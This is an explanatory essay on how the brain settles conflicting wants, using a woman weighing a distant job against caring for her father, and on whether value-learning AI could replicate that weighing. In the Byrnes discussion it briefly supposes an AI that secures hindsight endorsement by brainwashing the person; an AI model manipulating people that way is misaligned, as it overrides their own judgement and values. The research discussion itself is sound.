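# How the brain weighs competing wants, and whether an explicit algorithm could replace it

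## What the question asks

People often want things that they cannot have together, yet they usually end up pursuing one of them. Psychologists and philosophers have long tried to work out how the brain settles these conflicts. The question also matters to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, because a machine that acts on a person's behalf has to settle the same conflicts, and its designers need to know whether an explicit algorithm could do so without leaving something out.

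Suppose Ruth is offered a job in a city five hours away. It pays much better than her current job, and the work would interest her more. Her father is 81 and lives alone, ten minutes from her flat. She has visited him most evenings since he fell last winter, and he is unwilling to move house. Ruth wants the work and the money, but taking the job would end her evening visits. She also wants to be near her father and believes she owes him care.

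Conflicts of this kind are ordinary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Self-Regulation* gives milder cases, such as choosing between helping a friend move and relaxing at home. Ruth's want for money also partly serves the want it competes with, because the higher salary would let her pay someone to visit her father every day. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a preprint on how AI systems should treat preferences that change, describes nearly the same case, in which a person pursues income to support their family, but the growing demands of the work undermine their commitment to the family.

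### The terms

A *want* is any motive that pulls a person towards an outcome, from hunger to a moral commitment. The definition is broad because philosophers disagree about what moves people, a dispute Hartner describes in *From Desire to Subjective Value*. Supporters of the Humean theory of motivation hold that a moral belief can't move anyone without an accompanying desire, while their opponents hold that the belief can be enough on its own. On either account, Ruth's conviction that she owes her father care pulls her towards staying, so it counts as a want.

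The *weighing process* is whatever happens in a person between having conflicting wants and reaching a choice or judgement. Despite the name, the brain might not assign weights to the wants. The person might choose out of habit, or one want might keep the others from having any influence.

A *combining rule* is a stated procedure that takes several wants as input and returns a ranking or a choice. The simplest kind adds up scores. Suppose Ruth rates her options from 0 to 10 on interesting work and on care for her father, giving the new job 8 and 2, and staying 3 and 9. If both wants count equally, staying wins by 12 to 10. If work counts double, the new job wins by 18 to 15. The two options tie when work counts 1.4 times as much as care. The rule is simple, but it doesn't help Ruth decide until somebody can tell her where the scores and the weight come from.

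A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Such a function can exist only if the person can compare any two outcomes and her preferences are never circular. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that treating preferences as a black box is both a strength and a weakness of utility functions. An economist can use the function to model choices without knowing the reasons for them, but it also hides the conflict between wants. If Ruth stays, u(stay) is larger than u(go), whether she decided in a minute or after three bad months.

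*Value learning* is research on AI systems that infer what people value, so that programmers do not have to write it in by hand. In a dominant method, people say which of two answers from a model they prefer, and the model is trained to give answers more like the preferred ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers who work this way substitute preferences for values, and treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

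### Description, replacement and authority

Whether an algorithm could stand in for the brain's weighing is really three questions, which discussions often run together.

One question is whether anybody can describe the process compactly. A *compact description* is a model short enough to state and inspect that still predicts the results well. The psychologist Mark Muraven made two statements in 2017 that seem to give opposite answers but are compatible. In January he wrote in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* that human self-regulation relies on "relatively simple rules". In March he wrote in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* that people need "a complex algorithm" to resolve conflicts between their goals. A few simple rules that act on one another can produce behaviour that nobody foresees in detail, so there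 may be a short description of the rules even if there is no short way to predict the result.

The weighing process is *replaceable* if another procedure could take its place without losing anything the person has reason to keep. A compact description of the process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A large neural network trained on thousands of Ruth's past judgements might forecast her decision about the job even though nobody could state the rule inside it. And Ruth could have an accurate formula for her weighing and still have a reason to go through the decision herself. Sotala allows for such a person, who prefers to resolve any value conflicts without nudging from an AI.

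The result of a weighing has *authority* if it counts as what the person values, and not merely as what the person did. Behaviour alone does not reveal whether it does. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) lists what the same choice might express: a deep ethical commitment, a momentary whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to shape what the AI does later. Ruth could stay for any of these reasons, and an observer would see the same act.

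### How the answers come apart

Some results of weighing are easy to describe but have no authority. Sotala cites a task for young children called "Less Is More". The child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the treats from the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, following the simple rule of pointing at the bigger pile. Nobody would conclude that they value having fewer treats, but a model that infers values directly from choices would give that result.

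Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, quotes a related case from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. A subject learns to press a lever for cheese, and then somebody poisons the cheese. One of the brain's ways of valuing actions stores only a simple value based on how rewarding pressing has been in the past, with no information about what the lever delivers. It therefore keeps favouring the lever after the poisoning has made that value out of date.

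Adult biases can be just as easy to state. Muraven lists the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains among the influences on goal selection. If losses count double for Ruth, her decision may depend on how her friends word the choice. She may lean towards staying after one friend talks about the evenings she would lose, then towards the city after another talks about the career she would be throwing away. She would be unlikely to accept that her values had changed between the two conversations. A false belief can also distort what someone wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Ruth would be in a similar position if her father had hidden a second fall from her.

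It is harder to give an example of the opposite case, a judgement that has authority but resists description, because people can nearly always give some reasons. Suppose Ruth thinks for three months, visits the city, talks to her father and turns the job down. A year later, knowing how things went, she stands by her decision. Her reasons are real but do not add up to a rule. She agrees that she might have gone if her father had been a few years younger, or if she had a brother nearby, but she cannot say exactly which circumstances would have changed her decision.

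The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Sotala quotes, describes how people may reach such a judgement. They consider each party in turn, have a different intuition about each, and build a case for each side, stopping when one feels right. Sotala adds that an intuition on the losing side may come out weaker, so the order in which a person meets her dilemmas could affect her later judgements. If so, an accurate description of Ruth's weighing would have to include her history. Still, her failure to state a rule is weak evidence that no short one exists, since somebody who studied her choices might find it.

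A description can also fail by giving the wrong answer in the first case nobody had in mind, as Sotala's example from American law shows. The law traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above his land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". This short rule served well enough until there were aeroplanes, when it would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, appealing to common sense.

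A weighing may also produce no authoritative result. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 people or her own mother. They model a person as holding several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. Each priority completely ranks all the available decision rules and has authority for her, yet she may be unable to reach a morally authoritative decision between the priorities. They distinguish this from indifference, as when the trolley will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice can hide the difference, because she has to pick an option in both cases. If Ruth's wants conflict in the same way as the priorities in the trolley case, she values both her father and the work, and an answer she gives only because the deadline has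 come doesn't show which she values more.

### The question in AI research

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people value. In an early proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. In 2012 Muehlhauser asked whether one of three valuation systems in the brain might supply a utility function for that purpose. In 2016 Sotala argued that the standard concept of preference was insufficient for value learning, and suggested that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with good or bad feelings through past rewards. In 2017 Muraven proposed that artificial agents should copy how humans arrange competing goals, an idea he has since developed in *Creating complex goals*. In December 2018 Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive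 minds and AI alignment* described the mind as a collection of *sub-agents*, parts that each have their own goal, and distinguished four things that aligning an AI with such a mind could mean.

These writers and their successors combine the answers on description, replacement and authority in different ways:

- The process is indispensable: too complex to write down, and a person who gave it up would lose something that matters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closest, with the claim that humans have no single utility function and that a plurality of values is an essential mechanism for keeping intelligence adaptive and robust. Adaptiveness does not bring authority with it, though. A mechanism can serve an organism well and still return verdicts that the person rejects.
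- Only part of the process has authority, and a cleaner procedure could replace the whole. Muehlhauser leaned this way, tentatively. Yudkowsky was suspicious of so convenient an answer and warned that love and friendship might turn out to sit in the discarded parts.
- The process follows simple rules, and engineers can reproduce it, conflicts included. This is the view in Muraven's paper of January 2017.
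- The process has no compact description, but a machine can learn to predict its results. Sotala suggests that a value learner could model a person's moral reasoning and so predict how she would resolve an inconsistency. A faithful predictor would also reproduce her biases, unless something else told it which results to discount.
- There are no correct weights to discover. Spizzirri takes this from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Flanigan and Si need a weaker claim, that some conflicts in some people have no authoritative resolution.

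### Why the brain may not settle it

In a comment on John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, gives a reason to doubt that neuroscience can decide between these positions. Wentworth hopes for a mathematical formulation of human values so exact that it still holds when a powerful system optimises for it, or else for a "pointer" from which such a formulation could be generated. He argues that rough measures fail under that pressure. The hours Ruth spends with her father are a fair sign of how well she looks after him, but a machine that maximised those hours would soon wreck the rest of her life, and probably his.

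Byrnes says that his genes and some 1.2 billion seconds of experience (about 38 years) have given him preferences that contradict one another, that other people can easily manipulate, and that do not carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. He thinks the learning algorithm that produced these messy preferences may be tidy, and that scientists might one day write it down, though not the enormous amount of experience it learned from. Even with a complete account of what he prefers and how that would change, somebody would still have to decide what an AI should do when his preferences conflict. Asking him may not help, because he may not know, or may give an answer he would reject on reflection. An AI that aims at whatever he will endorse in hindsight can succeed by brainwashing him. He concludes that value learning is in large part a normative question, one about what ought to happen, and that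 any good answer is likely to be messy too. He compares this messiness to that of Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, which the podcast host Lucas Perry introduced as a way of synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function.

Another commenter replied that an AI need only do something no worse, as the person now judges it, than what the person would have done unaided, and that both the present and the later self should accept the result. As a first draft of a rule, the commenter suggested predicting how much each self would approve of each option, then choosing the option for which the lower of the two approvals is highest. The commenter conceded that an option might turn someone into a different person who then approves of it, without the present self noticing. Byrnes had low confidence in his own view, and the exchange did not refute the possibility of a short specification.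 But the proposed rule gives the present and later selves an equal veto, a choice that no brain scan could supply. Ruth's present self, with her father alive and ten minutes away, might not agree to give her later self an equal veto.

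## How the brain settles between wants

Researchers disagree about how Ruth's brain gets from conflicting wants to a decision. Some think it converts everything into one quantity and picks the option with more of it. Others think no such quantity exists, or that the brain has several decision systems, only one of which controls a given choice. The dispute bears on whether an algorithm could do the weighing, because someone would have to specify a different part of it under each account.

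### A common scale

Economists have long modelled people as if they gave every option a number and chose the highest. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a trained billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but need not know any. Neuroeconomists, who use ideas from economics to study the brain, looked for the number itself. They propose that the brain represents the worth of unlike things on a single common scale, and that people choose whichever option ranks highest on it.

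To map where the brain's circuits for valuing different rewards converge, Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had people who had gone without food and water make risky choices. A meta-analysis in *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) pointed to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, as the main area representing value on a common scale.

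Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, cites three findings about this region and the ventral striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. Activity there rises with the expected value of what a person is looking at. This holds for very different goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. The activity also predicts people's choices between such goods, or the rates at which they exchange them. Sripada adds that a common scale is efficient, because without one the brain would have to encode each trade-off separately (ten goods make 45 pairs) and revise many of them whenever a single good changed.

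If this is right, the last step of Ruth's weighing is trivial, because it only finds the larger of two numbers. Producing the numbers is the hard part. Sripada allows that the brain may value each feature of an option before adding the values up, and that each extra amount of a good may add less value than the one before. Ruth's fifth visit in a week may matter less to her than the first. Anyone who wanted to replace her weighing would need to know how the value of each good changes with its amount, and how much interesting work would make up for losing an evening with her father. Researchers can estimate such a trade-off in a laboratory, where people make many small choices, but Ruth makes this choice only once.

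### Divisive normalisation

Neurons can fire only so fast, so a brain that represents value in firing rates has to fit a wide range of values into a narrow range of responses. It might do this by *divisive normalisation*, in which the response to an option is its value divided by a constant plus the total value of everything on offer:

R_i = V_i / (s + ΣV_j)

Suppose staying is worth 10 to Ruth, the new job is worth 8, and the constant s is 2. The responses are 10/20 and 8/20, or 0.50 and 0.40, which leaves a gap of 0.10. Then another firm offers her a duller job worth 6. The divisor rises from 20 to 26, the first two responses fall to about 0.38 and 0.31, and the gap shrinks to about 0.08.

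Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change their order. But neurons are noisy, and noise reverses a small gap more often than a large one. If each response varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the response for staying would exceed the one for the distant job about 76% of the time before the third offer and about 71% afterwards. So an offer Ruth never seriously considers would make her slightly worse at choosing between the other two.

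In what psychologists call a negative distractor effect, people become less likely to pick the best option over the second best as the worst option improves. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* cites experiments that found this effect and others that found the opposite, positive effect. The conflict may come partly from differences between people. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style* analysed data that several laboratories had collected with the same task. People who tended to add up an option's attributes showed the negative effect, while those who tended to multiply them showed the positive one.

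Other results also fail to support a simple version of the theory. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, the worst option interfered most when it was furthest in value from the best ones, whereas normalisation predicts the most interference when it is close to them. The same data did show some normalisation between successive offers. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* found that all three snacks on offer affected people's choices, but this fits normalisation and several rival theories equally well.

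Normalisation would add only a short formula and a constant to a written specification, but someone would have to decide which options belong in the sum. In a snack experiment, they are the ones on the screen. Ruth's options depend on what she has thought of, and might include asking the new firm to let her work from home two days a week.

### Accumulating evidence

People take longer over close decisions, even when little is at stake. Hayden and Niv mention shoppers who spend so long choosing between brands of tuna that the time is worth more than any money they could save. Models of *evidence accumulation* explain the delay. In the simplest version, a running total starts at zero, and each moment adds a small amount that favours the better option on average but varies at random. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold on either side of zero.

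If the average step is v, the standard deviation of the noise is σ, and the thresholds are a and −a, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/σ²)). With v = 0.1, σ = 1 and thresholds at 5 and −5, that chance is about 73%, and the average decision takes 23 steps. Moving the thresholds to 10 and −10 raises the chance to 88%, but the average decision takes about 76 steps. A smaller difference between the options also slows the decision and makes it less reliable.

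Sripada counts the success of such models as evidence for the common scale. In some of them, a person choosing a car compares the cars on cost, safety and style and adds every advantage to the same total. That sum makes sense only if safety and style are measured in the same units. Walasek and Brown (2023) agree in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that the models assume this, but regard it as a fault.

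But a race to a threshold can work without any participant valuing an option as a whole. Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees looking for a new hive. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the swarm. A scout typically checks three or four of them, inaccurately, and advertises the site to other bees if it seems good enough. Supporters attract more supporters until one site wins. The scouts' signals correlate with site quality, so a researcher who recorded them might conclude that the swarm had calculated each site's value.

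An engineer could program the race in a few lines, but the program would still lack the weight Ruth could not supply, which is the size of the step when she thinks about her father compared with the step when she thinks about the work.

### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out a value when it needs one, but doubt that it usually chooses this way. Part of their case concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes where many researchers locate the common scale. In an early experiment there, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think the neurons reflected a comparison the brain had already made. But normalisation predicts the same pattern. With s = 2, a reward worth 6 produces a response of 0.33 beside a reward worth 10, and 0.60 beside one worth 2.

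They also object to how researchers measure value. An experimenter estimates the value of an option from how often the subject chooses it, so anything that influences choice, including attention and arousal, will correlate with the estimate. They suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a true scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never seen that pair before. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had tried this.

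Their alternative is that people and animals learn a *policy*, a set of tendencies to act in certain ways. One way to learn a policy is the actor-critic algorithm. The critic predicts how much reward usually follows from a situation, and the actor holds a tendency towards each action. The tendency to repeat an action grows if the action turns out better than the critic predicted and weakens if it turns out worse. Suppose four actions deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Training may leave the actor with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal now gets as much juice as it can, but its tendencies no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

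Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about two pairs of options. Both options in one pair sometimes brought a reward, and both options in the other sometimes brought a punishment. Participants later chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes brought a punishment. Someone who had stored each option's absolute value would not do that, but someone who had learned to favour the better option in each pair might. Someone whose brain stored values relative to the alternatives might also do it, so the result is clearer evidence against values on a fixed scale than against stored values in general.

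Sripada replies that the common scale is used earlier, during learning, when total reward determines whether a tendency grows or shrinks. That total already combines goods as different as food and safety. This seems right about the algorithms. Sripada also argues that an optimal policy contains information about value because it shows which actions bring the most. That argument is weaker, because Sripada's own definition requires a common currency to represent how much better one option is than another, and tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 don't represent that.

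Some newer studies of learning support Hayden and Niv. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* examined several datasets, nearly all already published, for the standard process in which people gradually adjust a stored value after each reward, and found no sign of it. People seemed to hold recent results in working memory and to repeat past choices until these became a policy.

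The evidence is mixed. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined programs that an AI system found for reproducing people's choices. In one task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. The program for this task did keep a value for each key, but it replaced the chosen key's value with the latest reward. The values of the other keys drifted towards an average of recent rewards. These stored values are very crude, and because points were the only reward, the task doesn't show how people weigh different kinds of reward against each other.

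The brain-imaging study *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* mildly supports the idea of a general value signal. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of whatever the person was about to do, whether accepting an option or exploring further. But a signal tied to the impending choice could also arise after the brain has compared the options, as Hayden and Niv suspect of the orbitofrontal neurons.

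If Ruth chose by a learned policy, her trade-offs would come from the rewards that shaped the policy and her history of encountering them. A machine could copy the policy and act as she does in familiar situations without containing any measure of how much care matters relative to work. It is less clear what the copy would do with the job offer, because Ruth has never made this choice before. Hayden and Niv could say that her brain would have to calculate here instead of relying on the policy.

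### No universal scale

Walasek and Brown reject the idea of a common scale altogether. They think people compare things by *covering values*, standards that apply in a particular context, and that people have no higher scale for comparing one covering value with another. This is a claim about psychology, separate from the philosophical question of whether some goods are incomparable.

Walasek and Brown imagine a university choosing between two candidates. The first has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can easily pick the better researcher or the better teacher. But they hold that if it has to consider both, nothing makes a 22-point lead in h-index larger or smaller than a 3-point lead in teaching.

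Traits can still be traded off within one covering value, such as teaching ability. Suppose that raising extraversion by one standard deviation improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and raising conscientiousness by the same amount improves it by 0.4. Then, for teaching, 4 standard deviations of extraversion are equivalent to 7 of conscientiousness. Research would need its own set of weights, and there would be no way to convert between the two sets.

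Most choices avoid the problem because only one covering value matters at the time. A thirsty person takes the sorbet and a hungry person takes the chips, without weighing thirst against hunger. When several values matter at once, Walasek and Brown think that people can either decide by one value or count how many values each option wins on. Counting would help Ruth little, because the result depends on how she divides up her values. The new job wins on money and interest, and staying wins on being near her father and doing her duty to him, so the options tie. If she treats nearness and duty as one value, the job wins by two to one.

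As evidence, Walasek and Brown point out that people are bad at trading even goods they know well. For example, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have. A believer in the common scale could answer that money is worth less to someone who has more of it. Walasek and Brown also suggest that people reverse their preferences because a new context brings another covering value to mind. They expect that many familiar context effects would vanish if experimenters told participants which value to use, such as a phone's battery life, but they offer this as a thought experiment. They admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, and base their case on how many puzzles become less puzzling without one.

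Walasek and Brown's account would make the combining rule very short, but most of the decision would depend on which covering value Ruth used, or on how she divided her wants before counting them. They recognise that no higher value could rank the covering values and that the ranking must come from somewhere else. A replacement for Ruth's weighing would have to specify that ranking.

### Several decision systems

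Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* traces conflicts in choice to three systems that value actions in different ways. The model-based system predicts where each action would lead and looks for the best outcome. The model-free system repeats actions that were rewarded before, so it kept favouring a lever that delivered cheese even after the cheese was poisoned. The Pavlovian system evolved to approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. In one experiment, food moved away from animals that approached it and towards animals that retreated, but the animals could not help approaching it.

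Muehlhauser hoped, with some reason, to find a utility function in the model-based system. If all three systems had the same utility function, they could still make different choices, because the simpler two rely on shortcuts. In that case, removing the simpler two would remove mistakes without changing the person's values. But he acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system had a coherent utility function, or how the systems combined to produce a choice.

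A reader of the post asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. If they come from the other systems, nobody can discard those systems and keep the values. Even if Muehlhauser was right, researchers would know where in the brain to look for Ruth's utility function but would still have to find out how it ranks the job against her father.

In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, the philosopher Haas considers how the three systems interact. Each system begins to evaluate the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy takes control, regardless of how highly it values an option, and the others drop out. Suppose that deliberation strongly favours one action while habit mildly favours another. If the situation is familiar, habit may have the higher expected accuracy, and the person then does what habit favours.

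Some of the evidence comes from experiments that make a reward less appealing after an animal has learned to work for it, for example by feeding the animal too much of it. If the animal then stops working, this suggests that it deliberated, whereas carrying on suggests habit. Haas notes that other researchers have proposed different principles of arbitration, and that the systems may exchange information before they compete. Haas concludes from the winner-takes-all principle that people cannot act against their strongest desire at a given moment, although they can control very strong desires, and do so better if they understand how their own motivation works.

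On an ordinary evening, then, Ruth might go to her father's flat out of habit, before weighing anything, whereas an unfamiliar job offer would make her more likely to deliberate. To reproduce this, an engineer would need to know how the habitual and deliberative systems each estimate their own accuracy. Arbitration selects only which system is used, and that system must then choose between the wants. If deliberation were selected, Ruth would still have to decide between her father and the work.

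### Distance from goals

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield address a gap in theories of learning from reward. A video game awards points for each success, but nature does not, so an animal has to generate its own rewards. They suggest that it does so by measuring how far it is from the state it wants to be in. The idea comes from older work on hunger, thirst and temperature, in which the body regulates each quantity around a *setpoint*. They extend it to goals such as financial stability and moral worth.

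If θ is the current state and θ* the desired one, a simple version of their distance is

δ = (Σ|θ − θ*|^k)^(1/k)

where the sum runs over all the dimensions that matter. The reward from an action is the amount by which it reduces δ. Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water, and k = 2. Its distance from the setpoints is √10, about 3.16. A unit of food reduces this to 3.00, a reward of 0.16. A unit of water reduces it to √5, about 2.24, a reward of 0.93. The water is worth nearly six times as much as the food, although an animal with the opposite shortages would value them the other way round. With k = 1, the two would be worth the same.

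Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices reflected both the size of each offer and the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. However, the game rewarded balance, and Juechems and Summerfield note that both animals ultimately translated into money. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes taxi drivers who go home after earning a fixed amount, even on days with plenty of customers. Yet animals also drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, so Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour comes from liking alone.

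Their account keeps different needs on separate dimensions, but it still combines them into a single number for reward, so it is close to a common scale. It explains why Ruth's trade-offs change with her circumstances. A week without seeing her father would take her further from one setpoint and make the next visit more rewarding. To use the account to decide for her, somebody would have to know her setpoints and the value of k. They would also again need an exchange rate, this time built into the units of the dimensions, for how many missed visits take her as far from her setpoints as a given shortfall in salary.

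### One thought at a time

Byrnes, who doubted that neuroscience could show which preferences an AI should follow, has his own model of motivation. He believes it, but does not claim that neuroscientists agree. In his model, one part of the brain, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a plan to go to the gym. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors then estimate what the thought implies, for example whether it will lead to something sweet or to tears. Older, largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, and rate the thought as good or bad overall. A thought rated good persists and can guide action, while one rated bad disappears and the cortex produces another.

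Byrnes argues that the cortex cannot hold two complex thoughts at once, because they would need the same cells in different patterns. A person therefore compares many options in sequence. She thinks of the gym, then of a café, and keeps whichever thought rates better. Byrnes cites recordings from rats that seem to imagine one route and then the other at a fork in a maze.

Byrnes also thinks that noble desires, like crude urges, come ultimately from innate drives rather than from the thinking part of the brain. In his view, this is true of a hunger striker's desire for freedom as well as the desire for food, since a system that only predicts the world would have no reason to care about either. If he is right, Muehlhauser could not obtain a person's values by keeping the planner and discarding the rest, because the planner gets its goals from circuits outside it.

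Even a short formula for the innate circuits would take its inputs from predictors trained by a lifetime of experience, and it would rate only the thoughts that occurred to the person. If Ruth imagined her father alone on a winter evening, that thought might rate badly enough to make her give up on leaving. If she then remembered that the higher salary could pay for a daily visitor, the revised plan would get a new rating. A program that had the formula and every predictor but did not think of the visitor might turn down a job that Ruth would have taken.

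## How short a description of human trade-offs can be

In Byrnes's model, Ruth's weighing could seem simple if we consider only the innate formula, but hopelessly complex if we include its learned inputs. Deciding which it is requires an exact measure of complexity. The obvious measure is the length of a description, which is easy to confuse with the time the described algorithm takes to run.

### Length and running time

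The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program is likely to be much shorter than the list of results. In this sense, Ruth's weighing would be irreducibly complex if no program much shorter than a full record of her judgements could reproduce them.

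A short program can still take a long time to run. Consider one that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111. Nobody knows a general way to find the number of steps without going through them. Someone might also write down the rule by which one of Ruth's thoughts leads to the next, and still have to simulate three months of thoughts to learn what she decides. That would make her hard to predict, but a machine that ran the rule could still do the weighing.

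A short program can also be hard to understand. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly varies the best programs found so far. It produced a program overnight that performed much better than anything they had found, and they had to work out why it did so well.

No general procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data. Researchers can prove that a short description exists by producing one, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists.

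People do not always make the same choice in the same situation, so a description of their choices has to allow for noise. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) treats a model of choice as a code for recording what people chose. A choice takes fewer bits to record when the model gave it a higher probability. Suppose Ruth makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, which take 100 bits to record without a model. A model gives 90% probability to one answer each time and is right 90 times. Recording her decisions with this model takes about 0.15 bits for each correct prediction and 3.3 bits for each mistake, or about 47 bits in total. The model shortens the record if stating the model itself takes fewer than 53 bits.

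The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the length of a model's full description, since a short formula can leave much of that description to its parameter values. Cueva compares two theories of gambling that have two parameters each. The first adjusts how much extra money is worth to people, and the second adjusts how they perceive probabilities. The second can fit many more patterns of choice, so its complexity penalty is 5.12, against 1.88 for the first. When Cueva simulated choices from the first theory, two standard methods that count parameters identified it only 48% of the time, while the compression method did so 99% of the time.

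### Completeness

Even an excellent model of choice will make errors if people are inconsistent, so its error alone doesn't show how much a better model could add. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

Here E is the prediction error. Suppose a naive guess has an error of 100, the best possible prediction has an error of 60, and a simple model has an error of 62. The model achieves 38 of the 40 possible points of improvement, so it is 95% complete. To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that stores the typical response to each problem, which works well only with plenty of responses.

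They found that cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete at predicting how people value gambles. The theory is a short formula in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Its squared error of 67.38 would have looked poor on its own. But the best model they tested of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete. Short descriptions evidently capture much more of what is predictable in some areas of judgement than in others.

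A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, a measure that is high when a model fits many conceivable patterns badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores a theory across all the parameter values it allows, so a theory scores lower if it predicts well only after tuning.

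Neither correction accounts for information that nobody recorded. If a researcher knew the salary of every job Ruth considered but nothing about her father's health, her reactions to his health would look like noise. A model could then be 100% complete without including his health at all.

### Consistent moral trade-offs

Before looking for a short utility function, a researcher can check whether any single utility function could have produced a person's choices. One test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which the choices violate if together they imply that one option is both better and worse than another.

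In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied the test to a dilemma about war. One country is certain to defeat another, but it can end the war sooner by bombing civilians, which would kill some of them and save a larger number of soldiers. Subjects said which outcome felt morally right. They could spare every civilian, save every soldier or, in most scenarios, choose something in between.

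Suppose a subject can save 6 million soldiers and no civilians, 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, or 2 million civilians and no soldiers. She chooses the middle option. If saving more of one group without saving fewer of the other is always better, she must also prefer the middle option to saving 5 million soldiers and no civilians. She then chooses between saving 5 million soldiers and no civilians, or 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. If she picks the 5 million soldiers, she contradicts herself, because the option she rejected is better than the one she chose the first time. No utility function that increases with the number of survivors in each group can produce both choices.

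In the study, 1,745 US adults each judged 21 scenarios twice. In the first set, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the second, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. About 71% of subjects chose a compromise at least once. A subject could violate GARP up to 152 times in a set, and random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Simulated subjects who responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian, but were otherwise random, had a median of 45. Real subjects had a median of zero. In the first set, 71% of real subjects had no violations, as did 59% of those who chose compromises.

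Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the average answers. If c is the number of surviving civilians, s is the number of surviving soldiers, and the second of its two parameters is rounded to 2, the function is

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

The weight on civilians, α, was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In a scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at stake, the best outcome at a weight of 0.61 is for about 2.0 million civilians and 2.9 million soldiers to survive. At 0.80, it is for about 2.9 million civilians and 1.6 million soldiers to survive.

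This is strong evidence that a compact rule can describe how people combine two moral wants. But one sentence about who was willing to fight changed the weight, and the formula doesn't explain the size of the change. Guzmán and colleagues think that one mental subsystem sets the weights afresh for each kind of situation, but they don't explain how. To describe that subsystem, somebody would have to say how every morally relevant fact affects the weights.

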